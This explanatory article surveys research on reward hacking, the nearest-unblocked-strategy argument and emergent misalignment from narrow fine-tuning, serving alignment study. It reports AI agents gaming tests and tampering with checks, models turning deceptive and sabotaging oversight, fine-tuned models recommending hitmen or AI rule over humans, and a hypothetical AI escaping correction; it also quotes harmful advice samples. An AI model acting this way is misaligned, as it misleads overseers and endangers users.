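# Broad generalization from narrow fine-tuning, and whether penalties on a proxy goal generalize too

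## Why might a penalty on one bad behavior leave similar ones in place?

When a language model misbehaves in training, its developers can lower the score it receives for that behavior, which usually makes the behavior rarer. It is less clear what else changes in the model. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have worried since at least 2015, before modern language models, that the answer is very little. The system might keep the aim that produced the bad behavior and pursue it by the most similar means that nobody has penalized yet. This worry rests on an assumption about training that researchers can now test.

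### How a model comes to pursue the wrong thing

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. This gives it knowledge, fluency, and the ability to continue a text in the manner of almost any kind of writer, including dishonest ones. The later stages, called fine-tuning, narrow that range. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses supplied by developers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

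The reward is the score a grader gives the model's output. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts people's judgments, or a program that runs tests. A penalty lowers the reward for a behavior the grader has detected.

Graders measure what developers want only approximately, and models learn to exploit the errors during training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an early case in which people trained a system to grab a ball with a claw, using their own judgments as the reward. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the judges, so they rewarded it. Behavior that scores well with the grader without doing the intended task is called a reward hack. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking in a way that suits coding agents,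 as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

A reward hack is a behavior that a proxy goal may cause. A proxy goal is something a model learned to pursue, in place of what its developers intended, because it correlated with reward in training. The standard illustration, which Ngo and colleagues take from earlier work, is a toy game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so another key always helped the agent earn more reward. When the experimenters made keys outnumber boxes, the agent still collected keys competently, though most of the keys were now useless.

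Ngo and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that, other things equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. The wrong goal can correlate well with reward for several reasons. Graders may make the same mistake across many tasks, so that convincing answers get more reward than correct ones. A model may also learn to pursue the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records. And some things, like the keys, correlate with reward only because of how the training environment happened to be set up.

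Suppose a coding model is trained with RL, and its reward depends on how many automated tests its program passes. The developers want working software, but the grader runs only the tests, so "make the tests pass" tracks the reward more closely than "write working software" does. By the rule of thumb, the model is therefore likely to learn to make the tests pass. Suppose the developers then notice the model hard-coding answers, meaning that its program recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing them. They add a penalty for hard-coding. The model might now write honest solutions, or it might open the test file and alter the tests. Altering the tests would be a neighboring loophole, because it serves the same proxy goal but the penalty doesn't cover it.

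Both halves of the example have real counterparts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's submission. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of unverified user reports from Reward Hacking in the Wild, 45 of 3,607 incidents are labeled "test tampering". We can't tell from either number whether a stable goal caused the cheating. A model could also cheat out of something closer to a habit, tied to one sort of task, and the argument that follows would then apply less well.

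AI models still cheat in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the ranking, cheated in 62.8%, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). These figures are averages over 25 scenarios, and they don't show whether the developers with the lowest rates achieved them through one correction that spread widely or through many separate corrections.

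### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much early writing on alignment, is the classic explanation of why penalties lead to similar loopholes. Ngo and colleagues credit the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of the risks of advanced AI.

Suppose a system gives every option *x* a value *U(x)* and takes the option with the highest value. Call its choice *X*. The developers dislike *X*, so they describe a region of options that includes it and subtract a penalty *P(x)*, large inside the region and zero outside. The system now maximizes

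*U′(x) = U(x) − P(x)*.

Outside the region *P(x)* is zero, so *U′(x)* equals *U(x)*, and any two options out there stand in the same order as before. The new choice is simply the best of what remains by the old standard. *X* came out on top for some reason, and options that resemble *X* tend to share that reason. So the new winner is often a close relative, *X′*, just across the boundary of the penalized region. (Often, not always: the algebra guarantees only that the next-best option wins, and its likeness to *X* depends on the domain.)

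As a hypothetical example, suppose the coding model's *U* is the chance that the tests pass, minus any penalty. Without penalties, *U* is 0.99 for hard-coding the answers, 0.97 for altering the tests, and 0.70 for an honest attempt at a difficult problem. A penalty of 1 on hard-coding lowers its *U* to −0.01, so altering the tests now scores highest. The penalty doesn't change the 0.27 gap between altering the tests and the honest attempt. A second penalty, on altering the tests, would make the honest attempt score highest. Penalizing shortcuts one by one works when there are few of them and the developers know them all.

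Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, which it measures by the state of people's brains. At first the AI tells jokes, organizes files and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages its programmers to give it more computing power, which widens its options, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and subtract 100 units of utility from any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the current schedule of prohibited substances, and it considers researching a new drug that is not on the schedule. They extend the penalty to any forcible drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging and, when they block that too, to pay humans to do it. After another patch, it starts planning an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. The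 programmers penalize persuasion as well, and the AI returns to helping landladies take out the garbage.

All seems well at this point. The AI keeps growing more capable until no one can edit it against its will. It then finds that it could directly alter human brains to make them produce their own opiates endlessly.

In this scenario, the AI behaves well for a while after each patch because the best option still available to it happens to be harmless. It misbehaves again only when its abilities grow. If the argument holds, good behavior after a penalty is weak evidence that the penalty worked, and even weaker evidence if the model's successors will have more options.

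According to the entry, the problem should recur only under three conditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that blocking one option can lead it to another that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant nearby options. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them plays the same role, but no one can similarly rule out every chemical substitute for heroin. Third, the developers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to patch its idea of a good position move by move. A coding model with access to a whole computer easily meets the richness condition, but it is harder to say whether it is searching in the relevant sense. Ngo and colleagues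 treat the extent to which such networks plan toward goals as an open question, and expect such planning to increase.

For example, companies that lose a profitable practice to a new law often adopt a near copy that the law still allows. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame, made very effective use of a rule that let damaged warships trade places with fuel tenders in the rear. The tournament's directors changed the rules, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One of the new loopholes involved a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the rest of the fleet. Eurisko met the conditions because it was built to search for winning designs under whatever rules it had, but a neural network might not meet them after a round of RL.

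Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback, raised an early objection to the setup. He commented on the Arbital entry that a system built to maximize something except where an ad hoc penalty forbids it looks so plainly doomed that people are unlikely to build one. He took the problem as a reason to avoid explicit goals altogether. According to the reply, the disagreement was over whether advanced systems, however people design them, will end up maximizing something over a rich space of options. Modern training doesn't fit either position neatly, because developers don't write down a utility function for a language model, but they do commonly lower the reward for a particular reward hack.

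### Learned rules and learned goals

Arbital's entry argues against expecting a system to infer the general rule from a few patches. "Do this, but not in some weird worthless way" seems like a simple instruction to people because their minds compress a complicated category into a few words. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is enormously complicated, and the set of things people consider worthless is even more so. A modest number of labeled examples would therefore be unlikely to teach a system what counts as worthless.

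Another version of the argument treats it as an open problem whether a system could learn from individual corrections what its designers want to prevent. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a rule against breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They add a rule for blue vases, then one for red, and so on. A child scolded for breaking the white vase would understand not to break the blue ones either, so perhaps the robot could generalize in the same way. It must generalize to some extent, since even the rule about white vases has to apply in other rooms and other lighting, but how far is uncertain. The ambitious hope is that rules about household objects could lead a system to infer very different ones, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. The fear is that it would infer something else that fits the same corrections,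 such as that it should manipulate the person who issues them.

Ngo and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that acquire their goals in training. Such a system may learn several goals at once, some that its developers want and some that they don't, and with luck the wanted goals will restrain the others. Their example is a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, some of the money-making strategies it can devise will probably be honest by its standard but dishonest by ours, and a strong drive for money will favor those strategies if they are profitable. The more strategies the system can think of, the more likely it is to find one of these. Similarly, the coding model might learn an aversion to cheating that covers hard-coding answers but doesn't quite cover editing a test that looks, on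 a generous reading, mistaken.

This version is harder to dismiss than the heroin story because it ends badly even if the correction generalizes a good deal. It also depends more on its premises that the drive for money stays strong and that the search is thorough enough to find small gaps. Ngo and colleagues add that supervisors penalize only what they notice, so a model may learn subtler misbehavior in place of the crude kind. They also worry that a model may learn to behave well only because it expects a reward.

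### What all the versions assume

Each of these stories ends badly only if the penalty leaves the ranking of everything else unchanged. Arbital's AI meets this condition by definition, since its programmers subtract a number from some options and change nothing else. The robot meets it as long as it treats each patch as a rule about one color. In the story of honesty and money, the correction leaves the desire for money unchanged.

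RL doesn't guarantee that penalizing one bad behavior will remove similar ones. When developers penalize hard-coding, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that produce all of its behavior. The adjustment might remove hard-coding but leave the goal "make the tests pass" and the other behaviors it produces, which is called narrow patching. It might also weaken that goal, or shift the model toward not cheating in general. Any of these changes would avoid the penalty, so finding out which one happens takes experiments.

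Ngo and colleagues themselves give an example that suggests training can affect more than the specific behavior it targets. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, so the training may have taught it something more general than its examples. But a useful skill carrying over between languages is fairly different from a penalty changing a model's goal.

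A more direct challenge came when researchers fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of bad behavior and found that they also behaved badly in unrelated situations, an effect now called emergent misalignment. If teaching a model to cheat on one kind of task can change how it acts elsewhere, penalizing the cheating might do so too. The coding model could then leave the tests alone even if no one had forbidden it to touch them.

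## What happens when a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior?

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write insecure code without telling the user. They expected no other changes, but in conversations unrelated to programming, the model also gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively, and argued that AI should enslave humans. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, and many other groups have since repeated and varied the experiment. How far the bad behavior spreads depends heavily on the model, the training data, and the questions researchers ask afterwards.

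### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the training data in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a fuller account published in *Nature*. The data consisted of 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with only code. The code has a security hole, and the assistant adds no comment or warning. For example, the copied file may end up with permissions that let anyone change it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks it hadn't seen.

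To look for wider effects, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled many answers to each. An unmodified GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence, so that incoherent answers wouldn't count as misaligned. Most later work counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a convention stated in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills, and that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman.

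However, the researchers chose those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On a separate set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, read the gap as a likely selection effect. In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the *Nature* paper, a referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o stayed at around 3% or less on the 48 questions. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher results for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. They also argued that the exact rate is not that important, because a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. That seems right about safety, but the lower rate is a better measure of how far a lesson spreads. We would expect a rate higher than 6% if the model's whole character had changed.

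Several control experiments narrow down the cause. A model trained in the same way on secure code showed no similar misalignment, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough by itself. Training on the same insecure code also didn't cause it when the users in the training conversations had explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance to teach a security class. Only the reason for writing the code differed. A third comparison was with a "jailbroken" model, which had learned to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with such requests but wasn't broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code model typically still refused them. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not just the content.

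The classroom control has not worked on every model. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, on both versions of the data and judged 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the classroom models 4.5% to 8.0%, so the innocent framing did worse, if anything. Differences between rates this low could easily be noise, and the two datasets did separate in the expected direction on a more sensitive measurement of how the first training step shifts the model's preferences. Still, the clear contrast in GPT-4o's answers doesn't automatically carry over to other models.

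Another dataset in the *Nature* paper contains no code and no advice. Betley and colleagues told a language model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 number sequences, which came out full of numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, but mostly when a question had the same format as the training data. Sequences from a model without the evil instruction had almost no effect. Format mattered for insecure code too. When the researchers required answers in the form of a Python string, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had looked fine when they answered in ordinary prose. (Some models misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt, which is a more extreme version of the same dependence.)

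This bad behavior doesn't look much like the pursuit of a goal. Betley and colleagues call it diffuse and not goal-directed, and in the *Peer Review File* they say they deliberately avoid claiming that their models have misaligned goals. The key-collecting agent of the previous section competently pursued one wrong goal, but a model that recommends a hitman in one answer and praises Nazis in another doesn't seem to be pursuing any particular goal. So these experiments show that narrow training can change behavior widely, but a further argument is needed to show that it changes a proxy goal.

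### Which models show the effect

In OpenAI's models, the effect grows with ability. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models, at roughly 20% in GPT-4o, and at about 50% in GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B.

Results are much less consistent across a wider range of open models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, each twice on secure code and twice on insecure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, including one about what the speaker would do after being betrayed by someone they trusted. When DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had been trained on insecure code, its completion had the speaker track the person down with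 a gun, whereas the speaker ended the friendship in the secure-code version. But only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse than their secure-code counterparts in both runs. Three other models were worse in one of the two runs, and the rest showed no effect. Model size correlated with the severity of the effect (r = 0.67), mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters.

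Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training to see whether the narrow skill and the broad misbehavior developed at the same time. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved copy that was not yet misaligned had, on average, already learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill. Stopping there would have produced a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally. The *Nature* paper gives less reason to expect early stopping to work, although it also found that coding behavior changed before answers to the other questions did. At least for code, then, a model can learn a narrow bad behavior for a while without becoming broadly misaligned.

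### Reward hacks

Insecure code is a somewhat odd case, since few developers would knowingly reward it. Reward hacks are closer to the problem of penalties, because developers do reward them by accident, and a model that learns one hack could go on to exploit similar loopholes.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on hacks of harmless tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein summarize the result as showing that this training could produce emergent misalignment, so harmful behavior can appear elsewhere even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. The effect was stronger in larger models, and weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

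Fine-tuning on hacks of real coding tasks gave a more limited result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that it made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. It did not make them broadly misaligned, according to Betley and colleagues' summary in the *Peer Review File*. The training generalized to other ways of getting around a supervisor, but not to general malice. An argument about neighboring loopholes depends mainly on the first kind of generalization, because whether a model that learns to cheat also praises dictators is weaker evidence of whether it will open the test file.

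Most of this evidence comes from SFT on hacks that someone else wrote, whereas penalties are used in RL, where the model finds the hacks itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an open-source RL environment built to induce reward hacking, and averages results over four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking also raised misalignment in this environment when the researchers did nothing to prevent it, which makes it less likely that the spread is only a side effect of imitation.

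### Bad advice

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made the effect easier to produce by replacing code with advice. They built three datasets, one each on medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes them as innocuous requests paired with subtly harmful replies, all written by GPT-4o. In one medical example, a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the assistant recommends vinegar if the product was bleach. In a sports example, the assistant tells a whitewater kayaker that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) counts 18,447 conversations across the three datasets.

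Models trained on this advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and more than 95% of their answers were coherent. Misalignment appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters, where training on insecure code had almost no effect. Later researchers have therefore used these datasets often.

The subject of the harmful advice a model is trained on affects how often it gives misaligned answers, and the effect differs between models. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Crime*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful advice in three fields. The table gives the models' rates of misaligned answers, as reported in the *Peer Review File*, and the zero rate for insecure code that Schreiber and Goldstein cite from the same work.

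| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Insecure code | 48% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 became badly misaligned whatever subject it was trained on. Qwen3-32B was more than three times as misaligned after training on bad medical advice as after training on bad legal advice, and insecure code had no effect on it.

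The tests may partly explain why training on bad advice appears to cause more misalignment than training on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became more misaligned on their 240 test sentences, compared with 28% of runs for insecure code. But many of those sentences concern safety and harm, as does reckless medical advice. On a test of truthfulness, which is further from the training data, only 7 of the 12 got worse, about the same proportion as after insecure code. Stopping training early also worked less well for medical advice than for code. Misalignment appeared when the models were on average 39% of the way through learning the task, and no model could learn 90% of it and stay aligned.

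*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) shows the same gradient within a single model, whose behavior changed well outside the training topic but changed less as the distance from it grew. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, its chance of a misaligned answer rose above 40%. In the career advice results, the researchers generally found the highest rates on questions about safety and harm, which they considered closest to the training data. Questions about the model's worldview and about everyday relationships also produced misaligned answers, but less often.

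Mixing in ordinary data can weaken the effect. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful and benign examples and found that insecure code had to make up 75% of the mixture before misalignment appeared, while 25% was enough for bad medical advice. In small models even half may be too little. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each trained on one of Turner's three datasets mixed half and half with normal chat. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Real training data rarely consists entirely of one kind of bad behavior, so the rates reported for undiluted datasets probably overstate what a few bad examples would do in practice.

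### What changes, besides the overall rate

Two models with the same rate of misaligned answers might have quite different problems, because the rate counts every kind of bad answer alike. A model with a rate of zero might still have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They used 3,202 test items and left out any that shared a subject with the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

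Their measure of change is the share of the available room that a behavior uses up. If *r* is how often a model shows a behavior before fine-tuning and *r′* how often it does afterwards, the shift is

*Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)*.

A behavior that rises from 10% to 28% has a shift of 0.2, because it has covered a fifth of the distance to 100%.

Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, averaged over the eight models, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also scored zero on the eight questions, but it shifted deception by 0.31. Scores on these questions track the overall amount of change fairly well (the rank correlation is 0.84), but they miss much of the difference in which behaviors changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least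 one behavior. The deception figures need some care because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of test items before any fine-tuning, so a modest rise uses up much of the remaining room.

The shift varied even more between models than between datasets. Ministral-3-14B shifted most, by 0.565 on average, though some of that may reflect a loss of general ability. Llama-3.3-70B came next at 0.306. Gemma-4-31B shifted by only 0.079 on average but by 0.425 on deception. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, at 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may not have reached much of this model's unusual architecture, though the result could also mean that some newer models resist the effect. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship with model size. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show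 how much a second run can differ.

### A line that predicts the spread

Despite this variation, the spread of a behavior partly follows a simple rule. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the rate of a behavior in its training domain predicts its rate in other domains. They studied two personas, meaning patterns of behavior that are consistent across tasks and can be described as a character. One persona gives unsafe advice, and the other is sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

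For the unsafe persona they fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on Turner's medical or extreme-sports advice. They then counted unsafe answers to new questions in the training domain and in other domains, such as cooking, home repair and cybersecurity. They varied the training settings enormously, so that some models learned almost nothing and others gave unsafe advice nearly every time. When they plotted the out-of-domain rate against the in-domain rate, on a suitable scale, the points fell close to a straight line:

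*probit(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × probit(in-domain rate)*.

The probit converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, with that percentage of the curve's area to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0, while 84%, 98%, and 16% become about 1, 2, and −1. The scale stretches the ends, where a small change in percentage points can be a large change in behavior. Going from 98% to 99.9% removes almost all of the remaining exceptions.

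The slope *β* is how many probit units the out-of-domain rate rises for each probit unit the in-domain rate rises. The intercept *α* sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%. If *β* is 1 and *α* is 0, the two rates are always equal and the behavior spreads completely. If *β* is below 1, the out-of-domain rate rises more slowly than the in-domain rate on the probit scale. The following table gives examples for two slopes, with an invented intercept of −0.5.

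| In-domain rate | Probit | Out-of-domain rate if *β* = 0.6 | Out-of-domain rate if *β* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 54% | 44% |
| 98% | 2 | 76% | 58% |

In the actual experiments, a single line for each pair of domains fitted all five models well. From medical advice to home repair, the line accounted for 97% of the variation in the out-of-domain rate, and its slope was between about 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. But each pair has its own line, so the choice of training domain still matters. Mukherjee and colleagues credit earlier evidence of this to Turner's group and to Mishra, Arulvanan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Domain-Level Susceptibility to Emergent Misalignment from Narrow Finetuning*.

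#### Settings that leave the slope alone

A developer who wants a model to learn something narrow might try one of several standard ways to train it more gently. A lower learning rate makes each adjustment to the model smaller. Weight decay keeps pulling the model's parameters toward zero. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, which restricts how training can change the model.

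None of these did much to the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, slopes with LoRA differed from those of ordinary fine-tuning by at most 0.13, and changing the weight decay also moved them by at most 0.13. The learning rate mostly determined how far along the line a model ended up. A model with a low learning rate gave less unsafe home-repair advice because it had also learned to give less unsafe medical advice. One way to understand this is that all three settings limit how much a model changes, and none of them carries any information about which subjects the change should apply to. (That is an interpretation. The experiments establish the pattern and not the reason for it.)

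Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to contradict this. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment but preserved 97.7% of the model's performance on the insecure-code task. The two findings may be compatible, though, because small differences near the top of the percentage scale are large in probits. For example, if the slope is 0.6 and a model shows a behavior 99% of the time in-domain and 20% of the time out-of-domain, the line predicts that lowering the in-domain rate to 93% would cut the out-of-domain rate by more than half, to about 9%.

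#### Training only the later layers

Training only the last few layers of a model did lower the slope for unsafe advice. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three neighboring layers at a time and kept the others fixed. The slope from medical advice to home repair was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last layers gave a lower slope than the first in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

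A flatter line can still sit higher, as the 16% row of the table shows, so slope isn't quite the measure a developer cares about. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of models whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points over all 1,450 comparisons, but by a median of 28 points where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in-domain. The method thus helps mainly when a model has learned the behavior thoroughly.

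Nobody knows why it works. One guess is that broad traits reside in the earlier or middle layers, so training the last ones can't change them. Mukherjee and colleagues tested a version of this by adding an "unsafe" signal to the model's internal activity at different depths, without any training. The signal had the most effect in the middle layers, but the slope showed no steady decline with depth. They also found the declining pattern when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so it may be general to fine-tuning and not specific to character.

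#### Sycophancy, and the limits of the line

The results for sycophancy were different. A model that learned to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about finance, security and sports at almost the same rate, and it made little difference which layers the researchers trained. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily, so the model behaves in new domains as if they had been part of the training data. Both personas came from the same kind of fine-tuning, so how broadly a behavior generalizes depends partly on the behavior, and we can't assume that a result about sycophancy also holds for cheating.

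The line is also less reliable for models that were not used to fit it. Mukherjee and colleagues left out each model in turn and predicted its out-of-domain rates from the other four. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. Some models were far from the common line. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

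The bad behavior here is also milder than in the insecure-code experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues rated the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repair with two methods. Their own method classed 25.4% as unsafe, while Betley's stricter standard classed 4.3% as misaligned. Most of the bad behavior that spread was therefore careless advice, and careless medical advice is much closer to careless wiring advice than insecure code is to advocating the enslavement of humanity. The slopes were similar under both standards, but they describe spread from one kind of advice to another.

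Finally, the models in these experiments started out well behaved and learned the bad behavior from examples, whereas a penalty acts on a model that already has the behavior. If hard-coding and test tampering decreased together in the same way they increased, then a penalty on hard-coding would also reduce test tampering, by an amount that developers could estimate in advance. But that relationship might not hold in reverse. For instance, the model could learn that hard-coding in particular is forbidden, and an experiment that only teaches bad behavior can't rule that out.

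## Why does narrow training change behavior so widely?

To predict whether a penalty would spread the way bad behavior did, we need to know why the bad behavior spread. Domingues and colleagues described that question as still contested in November 2026. The leading explanations involve what training examples imply about the speaker's character, features inside the network that many behaviors share, and how much easier a general change is to learn than a narrow one. These explanations are compatible and partly overlap. Another possibility, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, competes with all of them: training might adjust whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those adjustments might happen to affect other behavior.

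### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from pretraining, where a model must keep track of a story's characters to predict the next word. Its example is a passage that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote before any fine-tuning, in which a woman asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the passage well, the model needs some representation of what David knows and wants. In pretraining, the model learns to represent many such characters, or personas.

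A chatbot, on this view, is a model continuing a dialogue in which one of the speakers is an AI assistant. Pretraining leaves open what that assistant is like, and fine-tuning narrows the possibilities. Each training example raises the weight of the personas that would probably have given that response and lowers the weight of the others. Marks and colleagues put this in words, but it follows the logic of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

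*P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)*.

Here *P(persona)* is a persona's weight before training, *P(data | persona)* is the probability that the persona would produce the training examples, and *P(persona | data)* is its weight after training. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying the first two for each persona, we rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose that only three personas are possible, and that the model trains on code with an unannounced security hole. The numbers below are invented.

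| | Conscientious programmer | Careless programmer | Malicious programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before training | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of writing such code | 2% | 30% | 90% |
| Weight after one example | 47.5% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Weight after two examples | 3% | 30% | 67% |
| Weight after three examples | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

The malicious programmer persona is unlikely at first but soon dominates because it predicts the examples best. Someone who sabotages code is also more likely to give malicious answers about other topics, so training makes those answers more likely too, even though none of the examples concern hitmen or dictators.

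The same arithmetic explains why insecure code did little harm to GPT-4o when users had asked for it for a security class. All three programmers would supply it on request perhaps 90% of the time, so every weight is multiplied by the same number and the proportions don't change. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully the way praise for actual bullying does. Developers can use this effect by adding an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, so that the behavior is weaker evidence about the model's character. The account also covers cases with no moral content, such as a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century.

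In the table, three examples are enough, but GPT-4o trained on 6,000 and still gave normal answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues' account allows for this, because training leaves a spread of possible personas and the conversation helps select among them. Schreiber and Goldstein's open models are harder to explain this way, because they learned most of the insecure-coding skill before they became misaligned. If every example counted as evidence of malice, we might expect the skill and the misalignment to develop together, although a persona could also gain weight for some time before it affected the answers.

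What does the account predict for a correction? The overall rate of test tampering is an average over personas:

*P(tampering) = Σ P(tampering | persona) × P(persona)*,

where Σ means adding up over all the personas. Penalizing hard-coding takes weight away from the personas that hard-code. If the same personas alter tests, tampering should fall without any penalty of its own. If a different persona does the tampering, the penalty leaves it in place and might even make it more prominent, since the weight that the hard-coders lose has to go somewhere.

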